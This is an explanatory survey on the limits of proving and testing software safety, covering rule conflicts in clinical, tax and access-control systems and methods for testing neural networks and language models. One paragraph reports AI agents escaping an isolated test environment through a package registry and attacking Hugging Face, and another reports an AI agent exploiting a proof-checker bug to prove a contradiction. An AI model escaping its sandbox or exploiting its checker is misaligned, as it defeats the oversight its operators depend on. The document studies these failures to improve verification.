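No procedure can always determine whether a program is safe if the program can run forever and use unlimited memory. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote.

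Kang and Kim prove the general result with a similar construction. For any machine, they build a program that simulates the machine and violates the safety property if the simulation ever stops. As with Howden's test sets, a procedure that could decide whether each such program violates the property would contradict Turing's 1936 result.

This limit still applies when a language model suggests likely violating inputs. Suppose a search tries some of the model's suggestions on each program and, if it finds no violation, stops according to a fixed rule. Kang and Kim show that it will miss infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, somebody could list them in a table and check it whenever the search found no violation. The search and the table together would then classify every program correctly, which is impossible.

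Kang and Kim emphasise that particular programs can still be proved safe, as the repaired medicine-order check can. Undecidability rules out only a single method that works for all programs. They recommend designing a system so that a proof of its safety exists before anyone uses it, because some safe programs can't be proved safe in a given logical theory.

A time limit makes the question decidable, but the answer can still be hard to find. Pérez-Acle considers programs that must behave safely for their first T steps. One such program could run a safety checker on its own code, then break the safety rule if the verdict is "safe" and do nothing otherwise. If the checker finished early enough for the program to act within T steps, its verdict would be wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore spend almost the whole time limit on this program.

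Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs indicate that the difficulty comes from unusual programs built to defeat the checker rather than typical ones. A practical checker also doesn't have to judge every program. It can accept only those that come with a valid proof, though this means refusing some safe programs.

### Two claims that certification is impossible

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no method can reliably certify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended on every possible input. A reliable method would have to be sound (it approves only aligned systems), complete (it approves every aligned system) and fast, and Agarwal gives two reasons why no method can be all three. The first is the NP-hardness and undecidability of verification. The second, which Agarwal calls the statistical barrier, is that a fast method can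 try only a limited number of inputs. An aligned system and a misaligned one may give the same outputs on all of those inputs, so a sound method has to reject both.

The statistical barrier applies to methods that can only run the system. But Agarwal's definition also gives the verifier access to the system's code, which can differ between two systems that behave identically on the tested inputs.

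In Agarwal's example, a system has a threshold between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 for any input above it. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically on every input below 0.04 or above 0.06, so a verifier that tries only those inputs can't distinguish them. A verifier that reads the threshold can compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast.

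A verifier can distinguish the two systems with one well-chosen input, even without reading the threshold. Given the input 0.05, the aligned system outputs 1 and the misaligned one outputs 0. Agarwal avoids this in the formal lower bound by setting the limit for alignment after the verifier has chosen its inputs. But in practice, a hospital knows its safety property before it starts testing.

Agarwal also reports an experiment in which the verifier did read the system. It calculated ranges of possible values inside a small neural network and certified up to 49% of the region where the network should be safe. The certified part contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier can certify inputs without trying each one.

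The NP-hardness argument still holds if P is not equal to NP, so no fast method can be both sound and complete for every neural network. Agarwal is wrong, however, that the statistical barrier would remain for every verifier if P equalled NP. It would remain for an outside tester who can submit inputs but cannot inspect the system.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that any fixed proof system will fail to certify some sufficiently complex compliant behaviours. The complexity of a behaviour is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Hasan's theorem shows that, for large enough n, the system cannot prove any statement of the form "this behaviour is compliant and its complexity is above n".

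The theorem is correct, but the claim doesn't follow from it. The proof system fails because it cannot prove that the complexity is above n, a limit Gregory Chaitin established in 1974. It may still be able to prove that the behaviour is compliant. For example, a medicine order with a long, random note is very complex, but proving that the program stopped it is easy.

### What a proof leaves open

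A proof can be valid and the software can still cause harm. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, distinguish three gaps through which this can happen. The medicine-order check could have all of them:

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example | Can a proof close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation gap | The program passes its checks but breaks a written requirement | Five tests pass, but the program approves 1111 | Yes |
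| Requirement gap | The written requirements differ from what people want | The safety property doesn't mention pregnancy | No |
| Model gap | The assumed conditions differ from the real ones | The record says the kidneys are healthy, but the result is a year old | No |

The requirement gap can be wide. A program that stopped every order would satisfy the hospital's safety property, and a solver would confirm it. People often recognise a bad result more easily than they can state the rule it breaks, so some requirements become clear only when somebody sees the program fail. Adding detail to the model doesn't remove the model gap, because the more detailed model may also leave something out.

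Krentsel and colleagues accept that people can close both gaps for narrow, fixed tasks. Their example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps the last eight bits of the result. The requirement is exact, and the model can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs. But a proof that the circuit adds correctly doesn't show that it is fast enough or works at high temperatures.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment through the registry that supplied its software packages, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kang and Kim explain that the tests of the environment treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but the real registry could also be made to send requests to other computers. A proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, but the agents could still have escaped.

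Verified software can also fail when its proofs rely on assumptions that don't always hold. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs, including IronFleet. The faulty assumptions were mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code.

The proof checker itself may be faulty. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug in 2026 that an OpenAI model had helped find, and later fixed three more problems that AI-driven testing had revealed. An AI agent used one of these three to prove a contradiction in two ways. A contradiction lets anyone prove any statement, including that an unsafe program is safe. Engineers can reduce this risk by rechecking proofs with an independent program, or by keeping the kernel small enough for people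 to inspect.

Engineers can also check a proof's assumptions while the software is in use. Krentsel and colleagues recommend writing monitors for important assumptions and deciding in advance what should happen when an assumption fails. For instance, the hospital's software could check the date of each kidney result and send the order to a pharmacist if the result is too old.

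## Rule systems: gaps, conflicts and overrides between rules

Each rule behind the medicine-order fault makes sense on its own. Urgent specialist orders should go through without delay, and orders for patients with both risks should stop. The violation occurs only when an order meets the conditions of both rules. Benefits calculators, access policies and clinical alert systems consist largely of if-then rules, which can interfere in the same way.

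People usually write and test these rules one at a time. A team that writes two tests for each of 500 rules has 1,000 tests, but 500 rules form 124,750 pairs. Most pairs never apply to the same case, but the team has to find out which ones do. Covering all pairs of input values isn't enough to find them, because two rules may both apply only when four or more facts occur together, as in the medicine-order check.

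Hospitals can have many more rules than that. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, counted about 3,125 different alerts in the Mayo Clinic's records system. About 1,500 of them interrupt the user, and those alone form more than 1.1 million pairs.

### Four faults between rules

| Fault | Example rules | Case that goes wrong |
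|---|---|---|
| Gap: no rule applies | Approve orders for patients under 65. Send orders for patients over 65 to a pharmacist. | A patient aged exactly 65 |
| Conflict: two rules disagree, and nothing settles which one counts | Stop orders for patients on a blood thinner. Approve repeat prescriptions. | A repeat prescription for a patient on a blood thinner |
| Override: an earlier rule applies and the program never reaches a later one | Approve urgent specialist orders. Otherwise, stop orders for patients with both risks. | An urgent specialist order for a patient with both risks |
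| Chain: the result of one rule wrongly triggers another | Mark orders for patients with both risks as urgent. Approve urgent specialist orders. | Any specialist order for a patient with both risks |

An override occurs when rules conflict and their order determines which one applies, perhaps without anyone intending this. The program runs normally and gives no warning.

The chain in the table could begin with a safety measure. Suppose the hospital wants a nurse to look at risky orders sooner, so it adds a rule that marks them as urgent before the other rules run. A test of the new rule confirms that the mark appears. But the program now approves every specialist order for a patient with both risks, which doubles the number of violating orders to 131,072. If each of the four facts holds in 5% of real orders, independently of the others, the violation rate rises from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 8,000.

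*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), which deals with rules for ethical decisions, also lists circular and redundant rules as faults. A redundant rule may do no harm until someone changes one copy but not the other.

### Checking a decision table

A decision table has one rule in each row. The hospital might use this one to choose a dose for patients aged 18 to 100 who weigh between 40 and 150 kg, with all values in whole numbers:

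| Row | Age | Kidney function (%) | Weight (kg) | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18–79 | 50–100 | 40–150 | full |
| 2 | 18–100 | 0–29 | 40–150 | none |
| 3 | 18–100 | 30–49 | 40–150 | half |
| 4 | 75–100 | 50–100 | 40–60 | half |

Two rows overlap exactly when their conditions overlap in every column. If they do, picking a shared value from each column gives a patient who matches both rows. If they have no shared value in some column, no patient can match both. The ranges from a to b and from c to d share a value when

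$$\max(a,c)\le\min(b,d)$$

Rows 1 and 3 overlap in age and weight but not in kidney function, so no patient matches both. Rows 1 and 4 overlap in all three columns, for patients aged 75–79 with kidney function of 50–100% who weigh 40–60 kg. Row 1 gives these patients a full dose and row 4 gives them half. The other pairs have separate ranges for kidney function, so this is the only conflict.

We can find a missing case by splitting each column wherever a range begins or ends, then checking which rows apply to each combination. For kidney function below 50%, rows 2 and 3 cover every age and weight. From 50% upwards, only rows 1 and 4 apply. Row 1 covers every weight up to age 79, but from age 80 only row 4 applies, and it stops at 60 kg. The table therefore has no dose for patients aged 80 or over with kidney function of at least 50% and a weight above 60 kg. This gap covers about 10% of all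 possible combinations of values.

Four typical tests, one per row, would reveal neither fault. A tester might choose three 50-year-olds with different kidney function for the first three rows, and an 85-year-old who weighs 50 kg for the fourth. Each patient matches exactly one row and gets the expected dose.

*Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) turned this reasoning into algorithms for large tables. DMN is a standard notation for business decisions. The algorithms treat each row as a box with one dimension per column, so two rows overlap where their boxes intersect, and a gap is any space outside all the boxes.

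The researchers used records of 235,629 loans to build nine tables, each with about 500 to 1,500 rows and three to seven columns. The tables had no faults at first, so the researchers widened a condition in 10% of the rows to create overlaps, and narrowed conditions to create gaps. On a single processor core, finding the overlaps took 0.2 to 31 seconds and finding the gaps took 0.2 to 18 seconds, which is fast enough to run the check after every change. Because the faults were planted, the experiment gives little evidence of how common such faults are in practice.

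Someone also has to read the results. In a table with 1,492 rows, the new algorithm reported 812 sets of overlapping rows. A method designed to give the same output as Signavio, a commercial tool, reported 23,115 because it listed many overlaps more than once.

### Overrides that pass the check

In DMN, whoever writes a decision table chooses a policy for inputs that match several rows. The "any hit" policy allows rows to overlap only if they give the same result. Under "first hit", the matching row nearest the top determines the result. Calvanese and colleagues count a first-hit table as faulty if one row masks another by coming before it and matching every input the other matches.

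The medicine-order check passes when treated as a first-hit table. Every order matches at least one rule, and rule 1 doesn't mask rule 2, because rule 2 still stops orders for patients with both risks if the orders are not urgent or not from a specialist. Rule 1 overrides rule 2 only in part, which the definition allows.

The hospital can find the fault by checking the same rules under "any hit". It first has to rewrite rule 3, which begins with "otherwise", so that it applies only when the patient does not have both risks. The check then reports that rules 1 and 2 give different results for urgent specialist orders when the patient has both risks. Any team whose rules run in a fixed order can do the same and review the conflicts the order hid. Some will be deliberate exceptions, which a person can then confirm.

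Checking each table separately is not enough when one table's output is another's input. *Semantic DMN* (2018) extends the analysis to linked tables and includes background knowledge about the cases they describe. The analysis can then find results that can never occur because of how the tables interact. The background knowledge also prevents false alarms about overlaps that no real case could reach.

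### A conflict in the TCAS II requirements

TCAS II warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Its sensitivity level determines how early it reacts. At level 2, it warns pilots but does not tell them to climb or descend.

Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson analysed an early version of the system's written requirements and found that identical conditions allowed the system to move from level 4 to either level 2 or level 5. A separate analysis checked for every possible conflict of this kind and found the same conflict, according to the University of Washington slides *Deterministic transitions*.

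Unit tests might never have revealed this conflict, because a programmer could have implemented either move and a tester who read the requirements the same way would have accepted it. Checking the requirements themselves doesn't depend on either person's reading. In *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, Menghi, Balai and colleagues (2024) use solvers to check requirements tables in the engineering program Simulink. They point out that such checks can find errors before anybody writes the software, when fixing them costs less.

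### Access policies

Companies that store data with Amazon Web Services (AWS) write policies that determine who can read or change it. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, which translates these policies into formulas for a solver. Zelkova can check whether a policy allows any request outside a stated limit, or whether a new version allows anything the old one didn't. Although this checking problem is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as every problem in NP, AWS runs Zelkova many millions of times a day.

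Most AWS customers won't write a formal specification of who should have access, so AWS uses one definition of "public" for all of them. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024) explains this definition. A policy should name a limited number of trusted accounts, networks or users, and it counts as public if it grants access to anyone else. A common mistake is a misplaced wildcard, a symbol that matches every account. SoS-VO's *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control* reports that AWS built a feature on Zelkova that prevents customers from accidentally opening their storage to the world.

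The definition is harder to apply to internet addresses. D'Antoni notes that counting each address as a separate trusted entity may make a policy look public. For instance, an office network with thousands of addresses could be counted as thousands of separate entities.

AWS later designed a policy language with such analysis in mind. *Cedar* (2024) describes how a solver can check that rewriting a set of policies leaves everyone's permissions unchanged. Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids something, and a request fails if any "forbid" policy applies, in whatever order the policies are written. If the hospital wrote rule 1 as a "permit" and rule 2 as a "forbid", Cedar would reject the dangerous order.

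According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error. A permission can therefore take effect when a prohibition should have blocked it. Suppose one policy permits doctors to view records and another forbids viewing records marked as sealed. If an old record has no field for the mark, the second policy causes an error and Cedar ignores it, so a doctor can view the record. Cedar comes with a validator that can warn the policy's author about such missing fields.

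The developers also checked Cedar itself. They found four bugs in the validator while trying to prove it correct, and 21 more in various parts of Cedar through randomly generated tests. Because these bugs were in the software that evaluates policies, they could have affected even a perfect policy.

On its open-source blog, AWS argues that testing questions such as "Can Alice view this document?" catches only obvious problems, though AWS has an interest in promoting its own tools. The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* argues that access policies probably don't need formal guarantees, although the speakers built a simplified solver-based tool. A text search may be enough to find a careless wildcard in a short policy. A solver is more useful when several allow and deny rules apply to the same request, because no single line then shows who has access.

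### Clinical alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

In February 2013, the researcher Adam Wright was demonstrating an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston when it failed to appear. The alert should have reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients taking the heart drug amiodarone. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues traced the failure to November 2009, when the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099 but nobody updated the alert.

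The failure was hard to notice because existing patients kept the old code and still triggered the alert, while new patients wouldn't have triggered it for a year even if the rule had worked. The researchers estimate that doctors missed 9,774 alerts. A unit test using a patient record with code 40 would have passed the whole time.

The team then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts appeared. An alert for lead tests in two-year-olds had failed for 850 days, while similar alerts for one-, three- and four-year-olds kept working. Someone had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status without entering any values to match, so both conditions were always false and the alert could never appear.

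The researchers suspect that an engineer meant to edit a different rule. The hospital had no process for checking that other rules still worked after a change. The researchers estimate that about 177,000 alerts were missing, although the same child could have triggered many of them. Calvanese and colleagues' definition of a correct table includes a check for conditions that no input can satisfy, which would have caught this fault.

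False alerts are much easier to notice. After a software upgrade, the hospital's system suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy and produced many absurd reminders for other patients. Users reported the problem immediately.

A larger study, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), found the same kinds of failure elsewhere. It collected 68 cases from 14 sites in the United States. In 18 of them, an alert failed to appear. Users discovered 37 of the 68 malfunctions, and testing revealed only five. These counts understate what testing catches, because the study left out most faults that testers had found before the alerts went into use. But 31 of the alerts worked at first and broke later, so a test before release couldn't have revealed those malfunctions.

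Some of these failures occurred because rules shared a component. In one case, several rules used the same list of codes for coronary artery disease. An engineer corrected the list for one rule without knowing that another rule used it, and broke the second rule. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine more cases involving how patients take a medicine. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the medicine doesn't reach the whole body.

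Hospitals can catch some silent failures by counting alerts. When an outside service stopped sending advice about imaging orders, the number of alerts at one hospital fell from over 1,000 a day to zero. No users complained during the four-day outage, but automatic monitoring detected the drop. But counting wouldn't reveal the fault in the medicine-order check, because one missing "stop" in 160,000 orders would barely change the total.

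### Tax and benefit rules

Laws on taxes and benefits often state a general rule in one article and list the exceptions in others. *Catala* (2021) introduces a programming language with the same structure, so that each paragraph of the law can have its own piece of code. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, illustrate how exceptions can conflict:

- The tax rate is 20%.
- Households that earn at most $10,000 pay 10%.
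- Households with three or more children pay 15%.

If a household earns $8,000 and has three children, both exceptions apply. Catala reports a conflict instead of choosing one, and would do so even if both rates were the same. It also reports when no rule applies.

CUTECat searches for such households with symbolic execution. Legal calculations in Catala have no loops, which makes this method much easier to apply to them than to most software. For the French housing benefits, which comprise nearly 20,000 lines of law and code, CUTECat generated 186,390 tests in under seven hours of computing time. It can detect gaps, conflicts and crashes by itself, but a lawyer still has to compare the test cases with the text of the law to judge whether the amounts are right.

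Even a simple rule about age can have a gap. A person born on 29 February might turn 18 on 28 February or on 1 March. If the law doesn't specify which, the programmer has to decide. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) presents an analysis that finds where a result depends on how the program rounds dates. The researchers used it to correct the French housing benefits program, which compares people's ages with fixed limits.

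### Comparing related taxpayers

Tax software often has no practical test oracle, because working out the correct tax for thousands of invented people would take experts far too long. Metamorphic testing instead compares the results for related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct tax for any of them. For example, if two taxpayers differ only in that one qualifies for an additional deduction, that person's tax should not be higher than the other's.

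*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, 2022) derived such relations from the US tax authority's publications, with help from legal and tax experts. A program then generated random taxpayers and compared their results. In an open-source tax program, this revealed unreliable results when the tax was close to zero, and missing eligibility conditions in newer versions.

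The hospital could require that changing who placed an order never turns "stop" into "approve". When a patient has both risks, the program stops an urgent order from an ordinary doctor but approves the same order from a specialist, so comparing the two orders reveals the fault. But metamorphic testing misses errors that affect both inputs equally. A program that ignored pregnancy, for example, would treat both orders alike and pass the test.

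### AI models that turn law into code

Researchers are now testing whether AI models can translate laws into programs. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) got strong results using tax rules that people had already translated into a logic language, and suggested that AI could take over much of that translation. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) compares AI-generated models of Dutch environmental law with handmade ones, both in their structure and in the results they give when run. Comparing results is important because two models with similar structures can still disagree on a few cases.

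A program that encodes a law will pass if the person grading it has misread the law in the same way. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) therefore compared legal programs with what Korean companies had reported about themselves. The data cover 10,901 company-years and show whether each company counted as a small or medium enterprise.

When stricter limits took effect in 2015, an exception outside the main text of the law let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Adding this exception to a program Bae had written by hand raised its agreement with the companies' reports from 83–86% to 89–90%. Without the exception, the program would still have passed a test suite based only on the main text.

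It was also unclear whether these companies received a further three-year grace period after that date. Bae read the law as excluding it. The two readings gave different results in 189 company-years, and the reports matched Bae's reading in 130 of them. This favours Bae's reading but doesn't settle the legal question, since companies can misread the law too.

Bae then had four AI models write programs from different selections of the legal texts. No selection method did better across all four models. For three of them, Bae's own method had a smaller advantage when the programs were graded against the companies' reports than against Bae's reading. Bae notes that this was partly due to how the comparison worked.

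Bae cites work by Vernie and Grabmair, who used a solver to find the inputs on which different AI translations of European Union rules disagree. A lawyer can then concentrate on those cases. The method can't find a mistake that all the translations share.

### Rules that depend on judgment

Critics object that laws and medical guidelines are too vague for this kind of analysis. In Bae's example, German hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain operations, and whether a hospital below the minimum may continue depends partly on whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of decisions, the share of these sites that could continue rose from 34% to 64%, and no fixed formula can replace the judgment involved. Bae also cites a study in which legally trained people translated Australian copyright law into code and reached different results unless they first agreed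 on key terms.

A program can't determine what counts as a substantial doubt, but it can treat the answer as an input, which might come from a person or a learned model, and check the rules for both "yes" and "no". Suppose one rule says that a hospital must stop operating if there are substantial doubts, and another says the only hospital in a region may always continue. However "substantial" is defined, these rules conflict when the answer is "yes" for a region's only hospital. The analysts of TCAS II likewise didn't need a complete account of safe flight to notice that the same conditions led to two different levels.

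Finding no gaps or conflicts is weak evidence of safety, since a program whose only rule is "approve every order" has neither. Treating vague terms as separate inputs can cause false alarms, for instance if "frail" and "high-risk" overlap in ways the program doesn't encode. When two rules do conflict, a person has to decide which one should apply.

The hospital can use a solver to find a particular violation, such as the dangerous medicine order, by formalising one precise requirement rather than its whole medical guideline.

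## Testing decision software that contains a learned model

Suppose doctors start writing medicine orders as free text. A language model fills in the four facts from each order, and the hospital's software applies the repaired rules to them. The proof that the rules stop every order with both risks still holds, but it protects a patient only if the model detects the blood thinner. A doctor might write "on warfarin" (a common blood thinner), "warfarin stopped in May" or "wafarin 3 mg", and nobody can list every possible wording.

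### A network in place of rules

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight and adds up the results. In many networks it then replaces a negative total with zero. This network of two neurons makes the same decisions as the hospital's original, faulty program:

```
u = max(0, A + B - 1)
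v = max(0, C + D - 1)
stop if u - v > 0
```

Here 1 means yes and 0 means no. The value u is 1 only for a patient with both risks, and v is 1 only for an urgent order from a specialist. When u and v are both 1, they cancel out, so the network approves the input 1111, in which all four conditions are true.

An engineer can read this network because it is tiny and its weights are simple. In a real network, training sets millions or billions of weights, and few have a meaning anyone can identify. The code that runs the network does the same multiplication and addition for every input, so one test can achieve full statement coverage. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points out that a failed test doesn't reveal a faulty line of code. To fix the failure, engineers usually have to retrain the model, which may change its answers to other inputs.

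A model can also respond very differently to similar inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without intending the rewordings to trick a model. It estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million runs when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When a rewording asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently", the estimate was 19%. A tester who treats two such wordings as equivalent and tries only one could misjudge the risk by a factor of about 200,000.

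### The same input, run many times

A language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so it may answer the same input differently on each run. If it misses the blood thinner in a particular note in 1% of runs, ten runs of a unit test with that note will all pass about 90% of the time, and a tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

Rerunning failed tests can hide such failures. Suppose a suite tests the model on 500 notes, and the model misreads each one in 1% of runs. At least one test fails in more than 99% of suite runs. But if the team reruns each failed test once and accepts a pass, the suite passes about 95% of the time.

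Testers can make results repeatable by having the model always choose the most likely next word, but this shows only one of the answers users may get. Angell and colleagues gave five fairly small language models 313 harmful requests and compared this single answer with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
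|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The test oracle was another language model, which can make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the oracle was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

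For a random model, the violation rate combines two kinds of chance. Let w(x) be the probability that input x occurs in use, and q(x) the probability that a run on x breaks the safety property. Then

$$p=\sum_x w(x)\,q(x)$$

A tester who is limited to 1,000 runs and wants to estimate p should draw 1,000 inputs and run each once. The 3/n bound then applies as before. Running ten inputs 100 times each gives much less information about p, because it covers only ten inputs.

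Repeated runs help distinguish errors that vary from run to run from errors that recur on the same notes. One model might misread any given note in 1% of runs, while another always misreads the same 1% of notes. Both have p = 1%. Taking a majority vote of three runs reduces the first model's error rate to about 1 in 3,400 but doesn't change the second's.

Real models can resemble the second case. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. They took a majority vote of up to 24 answers to filter out random slips. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the model gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. In one, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

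Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes some 10 million ordinary samples. Kim and colleagues reduced this number by drawing more samples from values that had already caused failures, then giving those samples less weight in the estimate. In the best case, this cut the number of runs by a factor of 156. But the method has nothing to learn from until it finds a first failure, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare.

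### Neuron coverage

Branch coverage is of no use for a learned model, so Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. On three networks that recognise handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues took such differences as a sign that neuron coverage was more informative than code coverage.

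In the hospital's two-neuron network, the order 1100 activates u and 0011 activates v. Both orders are among the developer's five original tests, so those tests achieve full neuron coverage without including 1111. The violation requires both neurons to be active at once. Later coverage criteria count combinations of neurons, but the number of combinations grows very quickly as neurons are added.

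Evidence against the idea soon accumulated. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggested that faults credited to high coverage had been found by a deliberate search for errors. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of that number.

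Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended the comparison to language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than merely noisy inputs, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more errors, 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. Coverage did track how varied a test set was in most of the 33 configurations they tried. A tester could use it to notice that a set of notes is too uniform, though there are easier ways to do so.

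### Covering the conditions of use

Testers can instead describe the situations in which the software will be used. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* illustrates why the proportions of these situations matter with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. If users photograph four cats for every three dogs, the program's accuracy in use is 90.7%, which either tester could have calculated by weighting the cat and dog results in that ratio.

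The paper's main example is obstacle detection for trains, where the conditions include weather, track curves and signals. An engineer states how often each condition occurs and how the conditions affect one another, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. The dependencies are the hard part, as they were for the four facts in the hospital's orders.

The paper also replaces the demand for no failures with a limit, because it assumes that a learned model will always make some mistakes. Let p₀ be the highest failure rate the customer accepts and p the rate the developer expects. The number of tests needed is

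$$n\ge\left(\frac{a\,s(p)+b\,s(p_0)}{p_0-p}\right)^2,\qquad s(x)=\sqrt{x(1-x)}$$

The number a depends on how often the customer is willing to reject a model that is as good as expected, and b on how often they are willing to accept one whose failure rate is right at the limit. For a 5% chance of each mistake, a and b are both 1.645, and if the model fails half as often as the limit allows, n is about 32/p₀. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, n is roughly 32,000 tests. The rule of three needs only 3,000 tests but allows no failures, and the same model would pass all of them only 22% of the time.

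Even when the average failure rate is acceptable, the rate for one group can still be too high. In another of the paper's examples, a train may fail to detect at most one person in 100 million. It fails to detect light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about at the limit, but dark-skinned people face twice the permitted risk. The paper therefore requires the limit to hold within each group, which multiplies the number of tests.

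Chip designers developed a related method called coverage-driven verification, and makers of self-driving cars have adopted it. A team lists the ways in which situations differ, combines a few of them and varies everything else at random. For the doctors' notes, two of these could be how the drug's name appears (brand, generic or misspelt) and the drug's status (current, stopped or planned), which gives nine combinations. The team records how many tests fall into each combination and how many fail, then adds tests or finer divisions where the results look bad.

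Unlike neuron coverage, this kind of coverage would lead a tester to try a misspelt drug that the patient has stopped taking. It also works without access to the model's weights. But nobody knows the right dimensions in advance. If a tester never thinks of notes that mention a relative's medicines, the table will look complete without a row for them.

### Proofs about networks

A proof can cover inputs that no tester thought of, if someone can state the property. Suppose each fact in the two-neuron network can be any number between 0 and 1. For a patient with both risks, A and B are 1, so u is 1. Since v lies between 0 and 1, u − v does too. The violation occurs when C and D are both 1, because u − v is then zero. If the last line used u − ½v instead, the result would lie between ½ and 1, which would prove that the network stops every order for such a patient.

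In larger networks, these ranges often become too wide to prove anything. A tool can then treat a neuron's negative and positive totals as separate cases. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, although a good tool rules out many at once.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete, as Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) report in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*. ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses a neural network as its controller, is a standard test for verification tools. It takes only a few measurements as input, so engineers can state exactly which outputs are forbidden in which situations.

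Marzari and colleagues wanted to know how many inputs violate a property, because a verifier that finds one violation can't tell a slightly unsafe network from a very unsafe one. Their exact method works like this:

1. Ask a verifier whether the region of inputs contains a violation. If not, its violation rate is 0%.
2. Ask whether it contains a safe input. If not, its violation rate is 100%.
3. If it contains both, split the region in two and repeat the procedure on each half.

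On a toy network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimal places, the method found 8,951 violations among 10,201 possible inputs. The researchers proved that this counting problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The method could not handle even moderately large networks, so they also designed a randomised method that gives a lower bound on the violation rate with a stated confidence. A lower bound can show that a network is unsafe but not that it is safe. To get an upper bound, a tester would have to apply the randomised method to the safe inputs.

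All these rates treat every input in the region as equally likely, as in the first row of the hospital's table of violation rates. For free text, no formula describes exactly which notes say that a patient takes a blood thinner, so nobody can formally state the property the hospital needs. Engineers can prove narrower claims, such as that small changes to the pixels of a particular image don't alter the answer, but each such proof starts from an image somebody chose.

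### Forecasting rare outputs from smaller samples

A language model may receive billions of queries, far more than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's worst behaviour from a few hundred queries. They measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability q(x) above that the model responds with some unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would almost certainly pass a single test, but it is much more likely to produce the behaviour than a query with a probability of 1 in a billion.

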